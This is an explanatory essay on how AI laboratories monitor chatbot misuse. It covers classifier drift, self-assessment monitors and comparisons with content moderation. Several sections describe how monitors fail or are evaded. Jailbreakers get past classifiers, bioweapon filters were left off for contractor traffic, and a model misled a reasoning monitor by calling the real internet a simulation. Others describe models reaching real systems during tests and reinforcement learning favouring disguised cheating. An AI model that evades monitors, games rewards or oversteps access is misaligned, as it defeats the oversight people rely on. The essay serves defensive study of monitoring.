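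Another part of the evidence depends on the chatbot as well as the classifier. Participants who got past the classifiers usually received less detailed answers than an unguarded model gave, with lower average scores on seven of the eight questions. However, Anthropic notes that participants tended to move on as soon as an answer passed. A more capable chatbot might reveal dangerous detail even in a weakened answer, so Anthropic would have to repeat this comparison as its models improve.

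Anthropic expected that it could often fix a new weakness within 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers. For attacks that exposed a fundamental flaw, it allowed weeks or months to develop new defences.

### A wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release two months earlier. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the launch announcement, in which Anthropic calls Fable 5's classifiers an extension of its previous work "with extra coverage". The classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the software notifies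 the user.

It is unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic retrained its existing classifiers on Fable 5's answers or only added new ones. To miss fewer harmful requests, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than its other models, so the classifiers also block harmless and low-risk requests that are close to harmful ones.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries. It expected many false positives but thought that misuse in this field could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch to a weaker model. Days later, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. Anthropic was evidently still adjusting the filter after release, but one question isn't enough to tell whether it changed the threshold, the classifier or the classifier's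 instructions.

A wide margin also gives some protection against drift. Suppose the scores of harmful requests follow a normal distribution, and users of a new model phrase their requests in a way that lowers every score by half a standard deviation. A threshold that used to catch 90% of harmful requests would then catch 78%, while a stricter one that used to catch 99% would still catch 97%. Blocking a whole subject is easier still, because the filter only has to recognise biology and not harmful intent. The switch to Opus 4.8 makes the extra false positives less of a problem, since users with harmless requests still get an answer.

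OpenAI also accepted some false positives with its Astra model. In a post of 1 September 2026, quoted by Kelly of the software vendor Waxell, OpenAI warned that its system "may occasionally flag legitimate activity as potential cyber misuse". A flag could slow, pause or stop a user's work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. According to Kelly, Anthropic announced a release with fewer false positives in the same week. OpenAI didn't say in its warning whether it had retrained its classifiers for Astra or how it had chosen their thresholds.

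### The argument from continuity

Laboratories also have to judge how far evidence about old models applies to new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes an appendix on Claude Opus 4.6's continuity with past models. Anthropic links this continuity to a lower risk of distribution shift between testing and deployment, and to its trust in automated evaluation and monitoring tools.

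The argument for reusing a classifier is that it worked on earlier models and the new model resembles them, so it should work on the new one too. This holds only if the models are alike in whatever the classifier takes as input, and two models with similar abilities can differ in wording, layout, refusals and internal activations.

In Shire and Kim's tests on public models, AUROC barely moved, but false-positive rates often changed. This suggests that continuity between releases is reasonable evidence that a classifier will still rank texts well, but poor evidence that its old threshold will still be suitable. Anthropic's models are much larger than those tested, so the size of the effect could differ.

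Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) sets out a more detailed continuity argument about a different risk, that Claude Mythos Preview might consistently pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic reasons that earlier models could not hide such goals reliably across heavy use, so warning signs would have appeared if they had them. Because none appeared, Anthropic concludes that its way of developing models probably doesn't tend to produce such goals, at least in models with broadly similar traits. But the gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than between previous releases, so Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before.

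Reducing the weight makes sense, but for a classifier, a laboratory would learn more from comparing the two models' answers to the same prompts, or the classifier's scores for those answers, than from the jump in ability. Shire and Kim's probe lost half its recall on the second version of Mistral 7B Instruct, which was not much more capable than the first.

The argument also depends on monitoring, because a lack of warning signs means little unless someone would have noticed them. If Anthropic also trusts its monitors partly because new models resemble old ones, the reasoning is partly circular, and only direct tests of the monitors can provide independent support.

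### Monitoring after the conversation

Many of Anthropic's monitors work offline, checking conversations afterwards, so they can use larger and slower models than a filter that must act before the user sees an answer. In May 2025, Anthropic described offline monitoring as a way to find jailbreaks that people were using and to measure how often new ones appeared. The 2026 risk reports also cover offline monitors for Anthropic's internal use of its models, including the coding agent Claude Code. These monitors address harmful actions by the model as well as misuse by people.

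In April, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had improved since the release of Opus 4.6. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic didn't think these errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

Three days after publishing the April report, Anthropic corrected it to say that red-teamers had tried to defeat one key component of the system that monitors training, not the full system. A component's recall can be higher or lower than the whole system's, because other parts may catch what it misses or fail to pass on what it finds.

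Anthropic evaluated its offline monitors for the April report and again for its August *Risk Report* (2026), so its case does not rest on continuity with earlier models alone. The August report still gave experience with those models as one reason for thinking severe misalignment unlikely, but listed as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

### A monitor that changes with the model

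Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a method in which Claude judges each conversation it has just had. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how it works. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction that asks Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with a compact assessment:

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
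- what kind of harm it involves
- how high a priority it should have for human review
- whether Claude refused
- one sentence on what led to the assessment.

A separate classifier has to read the whole conversation again. Claude has just read it and still has the intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache, so it only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), puts the extra computation at less than 2%, compared with almost a quarter for some separate classifiers. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

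Anthropic trains this ability in two stages. First, the stronger Claude Mythos Preview reads the full safety rules and writes example assessments, which Claude learns to imitate. This stage trains Claude only on the assessment text, so it doesn't learn to imitate the harmful requests. The second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for a valid format, a correct flag, the right category, the right subcategory, a correct statement of whether it refused, and a priority score close to Mythos Preview's.

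#### What the 78% measures

At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they are not strictly recall.

Suppose the stronger classifier catches 90% of all harmful conversations and never flags a harmless one. Self-assessment then catches at least 70% of all harmful conversations (78% of 90%). If it also catches everything the stronger classifier misses, it reaches 80%, but the comparison would count those catches as false positives. Harmful conversations that both miss don't appear in the results. To find those, people would have to label a sample of conversations that neither flagged.

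Because harmful conversations are rare, most flags can be false even at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic therefore groups flags by customer every night, and its safety team examines accounts with several serious flags in one day. At that rate, an account with 1,000 harmless conversations would get about ten flags by chance, so 200 would stand out.

#### New harms and new models

Some results suggest that self-assessment can detect unfamiliar harms. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the assessment training and tested Claude on the missing category. Recall barely fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. Claude's general training presumably included text about fraud, so the test doesn't show whether self-assessment can detect harms that are new to the model itself.

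The monitor has also found misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. It once flagged more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate investment scams. Zhang and colleagues also report that its findings helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. These cases show that the other classifiers had gaps, but not whether the gaps came from drift or were there from the start.

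The method depends heavily on the model's ability. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures probably come from different tests. Although the four models differed in size and were not successive releases, the result supports Zhang and colleagues' expectation that assessments will improve as the models do. It also means a laboratory can't rely on this method for its smallest chatbots.

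The table compares self-assessment with the two other kinds of monitor.

| Monitor | What changes with a new release | What the laboratory needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier that reads text | The chatbot's style and perhaps the users' requests | Error rates on the new text |
| Activation probe, such as Google's for Gemini | The activations, even for identical prompts | The threshold and recall |
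| Self-assessment | The monitor itself, as well as the text | Error rates, and agreement with the previous monitor |

Self-assessment avoids the mismatch between an old classifier and a new generator, because the same model writes the answer and judges the conversation. A model capable enough to help with a new kind of harm is also more likely to recognise it. But developers still have to train the new model to give assessments and check how many harmless conversations it flags. If Mythos Preview remains the teacher, each new model can learn to miss the same harms.

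Replacing the monitor also makes comparisons over time harder. If the number of flags doubles after a release, misuse may have grown, or the new model may flag conversations more readily. Anthropic could distinguish these explanations by running the old and new monitors on the same stored conversations. That takes more computation than ordinary self-assessment, because at least one of the models has to process every conversation from the beginning.

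#### The loss of independence

A separate classifier may resist a trick that works on the chatbot. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) points out that self-assessment lacks this advantage. If a user has persuaded Claude to cooperate with a harmful request, the same model must then recognise that it should have refused. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with controls that the model can't override.

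How much it helps to combine two monitors depends on whether they miss the same conversations. Suppose self-assessment misses 22% of harmful conversations and a separate classifier misses 10%. If their errors are independent, only 2.2% get past both. If self-assessment misses everything the classifier misses, 10% get past both, and adding self-assessment doesn't raise recall. The misuse that only self-assessment found is good evidence that the errors of Anthropic's monitors don't overlap completely. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer and has kept its other classifiers.

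Self-assessment is also a weak guard against a model that deceives people deliberately, because the model could lie in its assessment as well as in its answer. A monitor for misuse by people can work well without solving this problem, but a laboratory shouldn't treat the monitor's results as evidence that the model itself is trustworthy.

The method works poorly as a real-time filter, so Anthropic uses it offline. When Anthropic tested it in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, partly because attackers could see immediately when an attempt had been blocked.

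### When the classifier doesn't run

A classifier can fail without any drift if some traffic never reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging.

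This was a failure of coverage, because the gap would have existed even if the classifiers had judged every text they received correctly. A drift monitor that compares old and new scores would have missed it, because these exchanges produced no scores. A simpler check might have found the gap by comparing the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the classifiers scored.

Coverage limits recall. If a classifier catches 95% of the harmful texts it checks but runs on only 90% of the traffic, it catches 85.5% of all harmful texts, assuming that harm is equally common in the traffic it doesn't check. Harm may be more common there, because many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors had no screening that could stop someone who wanted help with a weapon.

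After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and deliberate red-teaming accounted for all but 62 of the rest. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations contained information with both harmless and harmful uses.

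The result depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed, which can't be estimated from the random sample because that sample came from red-teaming, not from the millions of exchanges that Sonnet 5 had passed as safe. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" were now more likely. It also revised its estimate of what the risk had been in February from very low to low, because its report at the time had not considered the feedback platforms.

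In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key, a code that gives software access to the models, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, this route gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Waiting for better filters

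On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. With Fable 5, Anthropic had instead released the model with filters that blocked too much and narrowed them afterwards.

Waiting to release a new model gives Anthropic time to test and retrain its classifiers on the model's answers, but not on the requests the public will send it. Until release, Anthropic has to test the classifiers on conversations with staff, vetted customers and red-teamers, or on requests that people sent to earlier models. Some of the shift will appear only after release, so the first weeks of live traffic remain an important test of the classifiers.

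## Where a laboratory's monitoring differs from moderating a platform

Much of the evidence on drift comes from classifiers that moderate social media. A laboratory that monitors its own chatbot knows more about the text and has more control over when it changes, but it looks for rarer and more dangerous material. The table compares a platform with a laboratory that runs its model on its own servers.

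| | Platform | Laboratory | Drift is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | People and unknown language models | A known model, answering users' requests | Easier to handle |
| Access before the change | Usually none | The new model's answers and activations | Easier |
| Date of the change | Other people decide | The laboratory decides | Easier |
| Harmful examples for testing | Whatever users post | Answers from versions without refusal training | Easier |
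| Share of harmful text | About 1% or less | Often far lower | Harder |
| Wording of harmful text | Often insulting | Often ordinary technical language | Harder |
| New kinds of harm | New slang, events and policies | New abilities as well | Harder |
| Who can label it | Trained reviewers | Specialists | Harder |
| Length | Mostly short posts | Long records of an agent's work | Harder |
| The classifier's effect on the author | People learn to evade it | Training can teach the model to evade it | Harder, though partly avoidable |

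### A known model and a chosen date

A platform usually encounters a new language model's text only after users have posted it, and may not recognise it even then. If its classifier's scores rise, the platform has to work out whether its users, their topics or their writing tools have changed. A laboratory can give the new model the same requests that users sent to the old one and compare the classifier's scores for the two sets of answers. Because the requests are identical, any difference in scores must come from the answers.

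That test leaves out changes in what users ask, so a laboratory also has to measure errors after release. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic measured how often its filters refused real traffic in their first week. For the first version of the filters, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports additional refusals in 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations. The sample is large enough to rule out a 15% false-positive rate, but 19 refusals are too few to show which subjects cause the errors.

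A laboratory can also read the model's activations, which a platform never sees. OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyberattacks with GPT-5.6. However, the laboratory may have to reset the classifiers' thresholds after each model update.

A laboratory can postpone its model's release to make time for these checks, which a platform can't do with another company's model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it wrote that it had spent months improving the safeguards until they were "robust enough for a general release". For Fable 5.1, which was better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it kept working on the classifiers.

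Finally, a laboratory can collect harmful answers even when its safer public model rarely produces them. It can keep a version of the new model from before refusal training, or train a copy to comply, and send the harmful requests to that version. Collecting enough harmful answers to estimate recall might then take fewer than 200 requests instead of more than 100,000.

These answers may differ from those a real attacker would get, because a public model that someone has tricked into helping might add warnings, leave out steps or write in the style the trick requires. Recall on the compliant version's answers is therefore an estimate of recall on a real attacker's, and the laboratory should compare it with recall on the answers its red-teamers obtain from the public version.

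### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose 100 of every million conversations are harmful, and a classifier has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 80 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so reviewers open 126 conversations for each harmful one they find. If a new model raises the false-positive rate to 15%, as in the worst of Shire and Kim's updates, the classifier flags about 150,000 harmless conversations, and reviewers open nearly 1,900 for each harmful one.

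If π is the share of harmful texts, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, precision is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The table applies this to a million texts at three different base rates, with recall always 80%.

| Share of harmful texts | True alarms | False alarms at 1% | Precision | False alarms at 15% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (invented platform) | 40,000 | 9,500 | 81% | 142,500 | 22% |
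| 0.7% (random day of Twitter) | 5,600 | 9,930 | 36% | 148,950 | 3.6% |
| 0.01% (invented laboratory) | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 149,985 | 0.05% |

When harm is very rare, precision is roughly πR/F. If the false-positive rate rises by a factor of 15, precision therefore falls by a factor of about 15 for the laboratory, but by a factor of less than four for the platform where 5% of posts are hateful.

Few platforms have that much hate. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports that only 0.16% of Nigerian tweets are hateful. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% of what people see on Facebook. Platforms therefore face a milder version of the laboratory's problem.

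Meta nevertheless reports an enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures cover the company's enforcement decisions, which can involve more than a classifier's flag, so they don't contradict the table. A platform can also choose to act only on the clearest violations and leave the rest to users' reports. That is a poor option for a laboratory trying to detect requests for help with weapons, because a single missed conversation could matter.

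Rarity also hides a loss of recall. If the laboratory's recall falls from 80% to 40%, it gets 40 fewer alarms out of about 10,000. The number of false alarms would vary by chance by around 100 between one set of a million conversations and the next, so nobody would notice the drop. On the platform where 5% of posts are hateful, the same loss of recall would cut the number of flags from 49,500 to 29,500.

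*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting a model's unethical actions, counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70%. It assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, so a monitor that just meets the standard can have a false-positive rate of 2.8%. If only one case in 10,000 were harmful, the same standard would require a false-positive rate of about 0.003%. A laboratory would need more than 300,000 harmless conversations to see ten false alarms at that rate.

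#### Which harmless texts count

The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless texts the classifier receives. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that check records of an agent's work for signs that someone has hijacked it with planted instructions. One simple detector had an AUROC of 0.879. Its precision would be 7.6% if 2% of records were hijacked, and 0.4% if 0.1% were hijacked.

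The detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless records and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless records chosen because they resemble attacks. If 2% of records were attacks, precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless records and 3.9% with only hard negatives.

Kramár and colleagues found a similar gap at Google DeepMind. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, such as how a famous data breach happened. Suppose a new model is so good at security work that the share of such questions rises from 1% to 10% of harmless traffic. The overall false-positive rate would rise from about 0.8% to 1.3%, even though the probe, its threshold and its false-positive rate on each kind of prompt stayed the same.

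#### A second reader

A stronger model that checks the flags, as in Anthropic's two-stage design, also reduces reviewers' workload. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, sending about 8% of prompts to a larger Gemini model gave a lower error than either the probe or the larger model alone, though the uncertainty was large.

In the invented example, suppose the second, stronger model recognises 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Before the drift, reviewers get 72 true alarms and 100 false ones. After the drift, they still get 72 true alarms, but the false ones rise to 1,500, and the second model has to read 15 times as many conversations.

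Anthropic used this approach in September 2026 to look for cases in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. It first scanned 481 million internal transcripts for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to check 9,200 false alarms to find those four.

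Human reviewers can also dismiss true alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes mistook correct flags on flawed training environments for false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. A precision below 1% makes this mistake more tempting, since a reviewer who dismisses every alarm is right more than 99% of the time.

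### Danger without offensive words

A hate speech detector that relies on slurs still catches hate speech that contains them. Dangerous technical help may contain no words that mark it as dangerous, and a classifier can learn to react to the topic instead.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes probes trained to separate harmful requests from versions without the harmful topic. One probe was then tested on 296 harmless requests that mentioned the same topics for protective or educational reasons. At its original threshold, it flagged between 91% and 100% of them, depending on the chatbot. Probes retrained with such examples caught at least 98.4% of harmful requests at a 5% false-positive rate. A classifier that read only the words did just as well, so access to activations gave no advantage here. A language model had written the harmless requests to a template, which may have made them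 easier to learn.

In biology, guard models can react to the names of diseases as toxicity classifiers react to slurs. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six openly available guard models on 33 dangerous tasks and 40 legitimate ones. Llama Guard 4 caught the largest share of the dangerous tasks (76%) but also refused 55% of the legitimate ones. Five of the six guards refused a study of a meningitis virus and a project to control malaria. Shieldstral, a new guard from the French company Mistral, had an AUROC of 0.41, which means it tended to score legitimate tasks as more dangerous than the dangerous ones, and changing the threshold could not correct that.

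The test was hard on these guards because it put long biological data files directly into the prompt, and most of the developers had not designed their guards for this work. We can infer little from the results about a laboratory's own biology classifiers, which LatchBio could not test separately. But the results do show that a guard's good record on insults and threats is no evidence that it can recognise dangerous science.

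Sometimes no message is harmful by itself. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on serious cases where the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request. A classifier that scores one message at a time can't detect these cases, however well it ranks individual messages.

### New abilities and scarce experts

Suppose a user asks for a complete plan to break into a company's network. A weak model gives a vague list, so the laboratory may decide that blocking the request isn't worth the false positives. A stronger model might give a plan that works, in which case the same request should be blocked. This change in the correct label is called concept shift. The classifier's old examples are now labeled wrongly, and there may be no past conversations that show what successful misuse looks like.

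Platforms face concept shift too. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts it used to prohibit, including attacks on immigrants and LGBTQ people. But a platform that changes its rules already has plenty of posts to relabel, while a laboratory may have to imagine the first examples of a new harm. The laboratory does get some warning, because it can test a model's abilities before release and write rules for the ones that worry it.

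Labels are also harder for a laboratory to get. For their Twitter dataset, Tonneau and colleagues hired 36 annotators and trained them on batches of 100 posts until they agreed well enough. Kramár and colleagues needed cybersecurity experts to choose and label their attack prompts. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company about new biology rules for Fable 5's classifier, then created new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research. A few specialists can therefore shape thousands of generated examples, but if they overlook a danger, it will probably be missing from the examples too.

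### Long records of an agent's work

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that most of the hacking operations it describes relied on AI to carry out or coordinate the work, not just to answer questions. The evidence of misuse may therefore lie in a long series of actions. Each run in the four incidents in Anthropic's tests lasted about 10 to 34 hours. An attacker can also split a project between several conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI says that for Astra it improved how its safeguards handle context from more than one conversation.

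Agents bring a kind of covariate shift that short posts don't have, because a new agent may use tools that the classifier has never seen. Abbasi and colleagues measured this by hiding the names of tools from a detector that reads sequences of tool calls:

| | All tools familiar | No tools familiar |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| False-positive rate at the old threshold | 4.5% | 73.7% |

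Training the detector with some tool names hidden at random kept its false-positive rate between 5% and 7%, however many tools were unfamiliar, but its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794. The training nearly solved the threshold problem but only partly solved the ranking problem.

Detectors did worse when the records changed from synthetic to real. Those that Abbasi and colleagues trained on a synthetic collection had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.52 on recorded runs by five real models, no better than guessing. The tools, the tasks and the meaning of the labels also differed between the two collections, so the change of model isn't the only possible cause. A laboratory can avoid much of this mismatch by training detectors on its own agents' records, if it has enough harmful ones.

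### Training a model against its monitor

People on a platform learn to avoid words that get their posts removed. A laboratory can cause the same adaptation in its own model without meaning to. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many ways of doing a task, and training strengthens those that earn the most reward. If the laboratory gives no reward when a classifier flags an attempt, the model can earn more by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the classifier misses.

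Suppose honest work succeeds 60% of the time and earns one point per success. Cheating always appears to succeed, so it earns the point unless the classifier flags it, which happens to 80% of open cheating and 10% of disguised cheating. The average rewards are 0.6 for honest work, 0.2 for open cheating and 0.9 for disguised cheating. Once the model happens to try disguised cheating, training will favour it, and the number of flags will fall, which looks like an improvement.

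Anthropic faced this risk in 2026, when it built a classifier to catch models that try to break out of a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, Anthropic used a similar classifier, "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring", but it doesn't describe the modification. Excluding the classifier's output from the reward might not be enough, because a model that loses its chance of a reward when a task ends early still has an incentive to avoid being flagged.

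According to the same account, Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, because this could teach them to hide what they are really doing. It found that software errors had nonetheless caused it to train on that reasoning in some runs.

Written reasoning can mislead a monitor even without evidence of such training. When Anthropic tested new monitors on three of its incidents, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the most serious one. The model had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Fable 5's cyberattack classifiers would have blocked all three incidents, although other Claude models had produced them. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a related problem at OpenAI, where a model can behave better in tests while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

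In ordinary drift, a new writing style changes scores more or less by accident, but training a model against a classifier selects for whatever the classifier misses. Resetting the threshold won't fix that if the disguised behaviour now scores like harmless behaviour. A laboratory can keep a second monitor out of training and check whether it still agrees with the classifier. But if the laboratory uses the results to decide which versions of the model to keep, the second monitor gradually becomes a training signal too.

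### Open-weight models and old guards

All of the laboratory's advantages so far depend on it running the model itself. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* classes monitoring and access control as deployment safeguards, unlike data filtering and safety training, which change the model. When a laboratory publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the classifiers. The laboratory can't see those conversations, so it can't detect drift in them, and it can't update a filter that someone else has chosen to use.

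An open-weight developer can still test a guard on the model before release and publish the two together. It also chooses the release date, but it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Users may also fine-tune the model, which changes its answers and activations, so the guard's test results on the original may not hold for the modified versions.

A company that puts an old guard model in front of someone else's new chatbot has an advantage over a platform in that it normally knows which model it is using, but it shares many of the platform's other problems. The chatbot's developer decides when to replace the model, and a company with only API access usually can't read the model's activations or obtain a version without refusal training. The company may also have too little traffic to collect many harmful examples.

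Abbasi and colleagues' study includes a useful test of such a ready-made monitor. AlignmentCheck, which Meta published, is a prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal that the user didn't set. They ran it with two different language models on the same records:

| Model that runs the monitor | AUROC | Hijacked records flagged | Harmless records flagged | Precision if 2% are hijacked |
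|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 90% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |

Neither version had been trained on these records, and both ranked them well. A company choosing its monitor by AUROC would have seen almost no difference between them, but Llama flagged more than four times as many harmless records as the other version. Meta had evaluated the prompt on the same benchmark, so the results may be somewhat optimistic for both.

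Such a company can at least run saved requests through the old and new chatbots, compare how often the guard flags the answers, and read a sample of them if the rate changes. If the supplier allows it, the company should keep the old chatbot available until these checks are done.

### Moderation as a template

The best argument for using moderation as the template for a laboratory's monitoring is that the arithmetic is the same in both. Platforms had to learn that a good score on a balanced test set can coexist with poor precision in live traffic, and that a random sample reveals what a search for suspicious posts misses. They also work at a scale where rare errors matter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content it counted in three months. Meta also publishes estimates of how much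 harmful content remains and how often its enforcement is correct. Laboratories could publish similar figures for each new model, which would make drift between releases much easier to see.

Moderation depends on feedback that a laboratory often lacks. People who see a hateful post can report it, and Tonneau and colleagues note that platforms use such reports alongside their classifiers. Someone who wanted dangerous help and received it won't report it. A platform can also remove a post it missed, whereas a laboratory can't take back instructions that a user has already read. Learning from mistakes in live traffic is therefore a reasonable way to improve a hate speech detector, but a much worse way to discover that a biological weapons classifier no longer works.

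A platform can also tolerate more missed content than a laboratory can. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that moderators who read the highest-scoring 1% of tweets would find only 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most languages and countries. A platform may accept that result because reviewing more tweets costs money and most of the remaining posts do limited damage. A laboratory that found only 40% of serious attempts to get help with a weapon would have to change the system, for example by blocking the whole subject or restricting who can use the model.

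Laboratories can therefore learn from content moderation how to measure a classifier, but it is a poor guide to how many errors they should accept. A laboratory can also test its classifier on a new model's text before release. A platform has to wait for new text to arrive, whereas a laboratory can generate it and delay the launch if the results are bad.
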